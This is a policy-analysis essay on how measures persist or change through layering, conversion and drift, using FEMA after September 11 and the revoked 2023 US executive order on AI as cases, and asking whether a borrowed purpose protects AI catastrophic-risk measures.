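A competing explanation is that policies last because people stop paying attention once a vote is over. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of American state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support, and its data fit better with this loss of attention. If so, a law can survive without loyal defenders because nobody bothers to repeal it. This would help statutes much more than executive orders, which a new president can cancel with a signature.

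### Layering, conversion and drift

A measure can also change a great deal without anyone repealing it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker studied American social programmes that had kept much the same rules since the 1970s but protected people against a shrinking share of life's risks. He described three ways that measures change without repeal. Mahoney and Thelen later applied the same ideas to institutions in general in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010).

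**Layering** means adding new rules while the old ones stay in force. American conservatives could not abolish Social Security, the public pension, so they created tax breaks for private retirement accounts alongside it. In AI policy, California's 2026 laws on certifying and registering auditors add a layer to SB 53. They may strengthen it, but a later layer, such as immunity for companies that hire a certified auditor, could weaken it.

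**Conversion** means putting existing rules to a new use. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering power to require companies to report on the training of AI models.

**Drift** means that the rules stay fixed while the world changes. Hacker's example is a 1974 employee benefits law, in which a little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause. A federal law that overrode state AI rules and set few of its own could work in much the same way.

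A threshold based on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, can drift too. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, and its developer would have no duties under the law. Meanwhile, as companies spend more on training, some fairly harmless models may exceed the threshold. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them, so a company that prefers the old threshold only has to persuade legislators not to act.

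Hacker thought the type of change depended on how hard it is to pass a new law and how much discretion the existing law gives the people who carry it out. Mahoney and Thelen adapted his scheme, but their expectations differ from his for every combination of these two factors. In the table, "revision" and "displacement" both mean openly replacing the old rules.

| Passing a new law | Discretion under the old law | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
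|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Little | Drift | Layering |
| Hard | Much | Conversion | Drift |
| Easy | Little | Layering | Displacement |
| Easy | Much | Revision | Conversion |

Mahoney and Thelen assume that a group strong enough to block a new law can usually block a new use of an old one. Hacker thinks that blocked legislation pushes people to look for an old law they can put to a new use. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act fits Hacker's view better, since Congress was passing almost nothing on AI and the Act gave the president broad discretion. The disagreement makes the theory hard to use for predictions, and one case can't settle it.

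Conversion can also make a weak measure stronger. Mahoney and Thelen cite Robert Lieberman's research on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress deliberately made weak in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges interpreted the law broadly, which led to one of the strongest systems of affirmative action in the world. So advocates who get only a weak AI law may still succeed if the agency and some outside groups want to build on it.

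### FEMA before and after September 11

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's help after disasters, and its purpose has shifted several times. Patrick Roberts, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, describes how President Reagan turned it towards preparing for nuclear war. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, the national security division controlled FEMA's advanced satellite phones, so the hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack.

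In 1993 FEMA's new director, James Lee Witt, closed its national security division. He moved more than 100 defence and security staff to other duties, and nearly 40% of the employees with security clearances lost them. He organised the agency around "all hazards", which meant favouring staff and equipment useful in many kinds of disaster. The agency's reputation recovered quickly.

After the attacks of September 11, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, and FEMA became part of it in 2003. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), finds little in the attacks to justify the move, since rescue services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well. The failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control, but the FBI and the CIA had enough political influence to stay out of the new department, while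 FEMA did not. The law that created the department also moved FEMA's preparedness work to a separate office, so the people who planned for disasters no longer worked with the people who responded to them.

Most of the new money was meant for terrorism preparedness. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, put the Department of Homeland Security's grants to state and local governments at $11.3 billion over four years, or about $2.8 billion a year. FEMA's core operating budget was slightly below $1 billion at the time, according to the Heritage Foundation. The department wanted most of its grants for police, firefighters and other first responders to be spent on preparing for terrorism, although GAO noted that much of what they bought could help in any emergency. ABC News' *FEMA Was Unprepared for Katrina Relief Effort, Insiders Say* (2005) reported that anti-terrorism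 programmes received 75 cents of every dollar spent on emergency preparedness.

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Help was late and disorganised. A year earlier, officials from 50 organisations had rehearsed for a very similar storm, but FEMA's funding for the exercise ended before they had worked out what to do if communications failed. According to the Senate report *Hurricane Katrina*, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told investigators that he had repeatedly warned the White House about shortages of money and staff, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

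The sociologist Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, concluded that counter-terrorism was taking budget and skills away from FEMA's work on natural disasters, as it had under Reagan. Birkland broadly agrees that the focus on terrorism did serious damage, but he dates the start of FEMA's decline to the Bush administration's decision, before September 11, to end a programme that helped towns reduce their risks in advance. He also accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the FEMA of the 1990s. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report, also found the Department of Homeland Security unprepared but described parts of FEMA's response as larger than ever before.

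Roberts disputes the claim about money. He found that federal grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. This is compatible with 75 cents in the dollar going to terrorism. If a city's grants for natural disasters rise from $1 million to $1.1 million and it also gets $3.3 million for terrorism, three quarters of its money is for terrorism, but its disaster planners have lost no funding. Roberts thinks natural disasters lost attention instead, because state and local officials were busy writing plans for terrorist attacks and often neglected to update the ones for floods and hurricanes.

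He also points out that under Witt's reforms, FEMA became good at handling natural disasters partly by neglecting terrorism. Before 2001, a national commission had judged it unfit to lead domestic security. A clear purpose, whatever it is, can thus weaken an agency's work outside that purpose.

Research on a wider range of agencies suggests caution in generalizing from FEMA. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) examines 25 years of American policy on public risks. The threat of terrorism disrupted some policy areas and left others largely alone, and the creation of the new department changed agencies' involvement less than the researchers had expected. They attribute this to the existing policy subsystems, whose members kept doing their usual work. FEMA could still have been hit hard while most agencies were not. But a new purpose at the top of a department clearly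 doesn't transform everything beneath it, and an agency with strong outside supporters is probably safer from disruption.

In 2006 Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA but left the agency in the Department of Homeland Security. According to an expert quoted in The Lens' *FEMA failures in Katrina aftermath serve as stark warning*, FEMA improved over the next two decades, until it began losing staff in January 2025. The department's stated purpose had not changed, so leadership and staffing matter a good deal by themselves.

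### The 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 contained the first federal duty aimed at frontier developers. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and their safety test results. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower.

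Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies to find out whether American industry can meet defence needs. The formal purpose of the reports was therefore national defence. This legal basis was adequate for collecting information, but it gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

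The Commerce Department sent out a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything done under the AI order and undo whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI.

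The reporting duty ended, but other parts of the programme survived:

- The government's AI testing institute stayed open under a new name, with voluntary agreements to test companies' models. Kraus notes that it also got the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is a clear case of conversion.
- In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI, but it kept chief AI officers in the agencies and extra safeguards for high-impact uses.
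- The threshold of 10²⁶ operations lived on in California's SB 53.
- DNA screening remained federal policy.

The reporting duty's legal basis may not explain its loss. The wartime production law behind it was still in force when Trump took office, so he could have kept the duty on the same basis. Critics had called this use of the law an overreach, and a company might have won a lawsuit over it, but no court ruled on the question.

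Trump could end the reporting duty so quickly because it wasn't written into a statute. In March 2025 he also urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories, but Congress didn't. Companies and states had billions of dollars at stake in that law, while the reporting duty had no constituency with money at stake, so the law's survival fits Patashnik's argument as well.

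Partisan association looks like an important reason for the revocation of Biden's AI order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order also covered civil rights, workers and bias. Kraus reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Trump's AI Action Plan also suggests that this association mattered, since it recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk framework rather than abolishing it.

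Biden's January 2025 order on cybersecurity also lacked a statute of its own, but Trump amended it in June and kept much of its content. Cybersecurity had support in both parties. The most plausible account is that Trump ended the AI duty because it was associated with one party, and could do so because it had no statute, while the borrowed legal basis mattered much less. The duty's defence purpose did little to protect it, perhaps because it was one section of a very long order that the public knew as Biden's plan for AI. By late 2026 the same administration was telling frontier developers to hire outside auditors, so its hostility to safety measures was not permanent.

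### Can a borrowed purpose protect a measure?

FEMA's experience suggests that a measure will gradually come to serve its stated purpose, whatever its first advocates wanted. The opposing argument is that a second purpose leads officials to continue a measure after they lose interest in the first. Whittlestone's examples of AI safety work with a second purpose include using AI to speed up vaccine development and preparing for AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. A government unconcerned with extinction would still have reasons to continue either one.

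Some historical evidence supports this. Mahoney and Thelen describe Alan Jacobs's research on Social Security, which workers and employers fund through contributions. President Franklin Roosevelt chose this method in the 1930s to stop populists from expanding the programme recklessly, and decades later it helped protect the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. DNA screening, which has two justifications, also outlasted a change of president.

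But a measure justified by a problem other than the one it was meant to address can lose that justification when the problem goes away. Patashnik and Zelizer mention the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave unemployed young men work during the Depression. The Second World War ended mass unemployment, and the programme lost its justification. If Congress justified an AI law only by the break-ins of 2026, opponents could argue after a few years without more break-ins that the law was no longer needed.

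The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate a measure's survival from its content. Britain's AI testing institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is still open. The new name protected the institute's work if its staff still study loss of control, but only the organisation if they have moved almost entirely to cybercrime. FEMA also survived the years when it focused on counter-terrorism, but its hurricane planning suffered.

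To find out which view is right more often, researchers could match AI measures that have similar duties and the same legal form but different stated purposes. They should compare statutes with statutes, because otherwise the revocation of executive orders would dominate the results. They would then follow each pair through at least one change of government and record whether each measure survived, how many staff worked on catastrophic risk, and what share of its tests or inspections concerned that risk.

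If borrowed purposes crowd out work on catastrophic risk, measures that have them will survive about as often as others, but less and less of that work will be done under them. If borrowed purposes protect measures, those measures will survive more often, and the work will continue even under governments with no interest in it. Staff lists, budgets and published test results would be better evidence than mission statements, which officials can easily rewrite.

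Advocates tend to present a catastrophic-risk measure as serving another purpose when the politics are already hostile. Those measures therefore start at a disadvantage, which complicates comparisons with other measures. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing measures from the same legislature and year. They would also need to check whether outside groups, such as auditors, have a stake in the work on catastrophic risk, because that work might then continue under almost any title.
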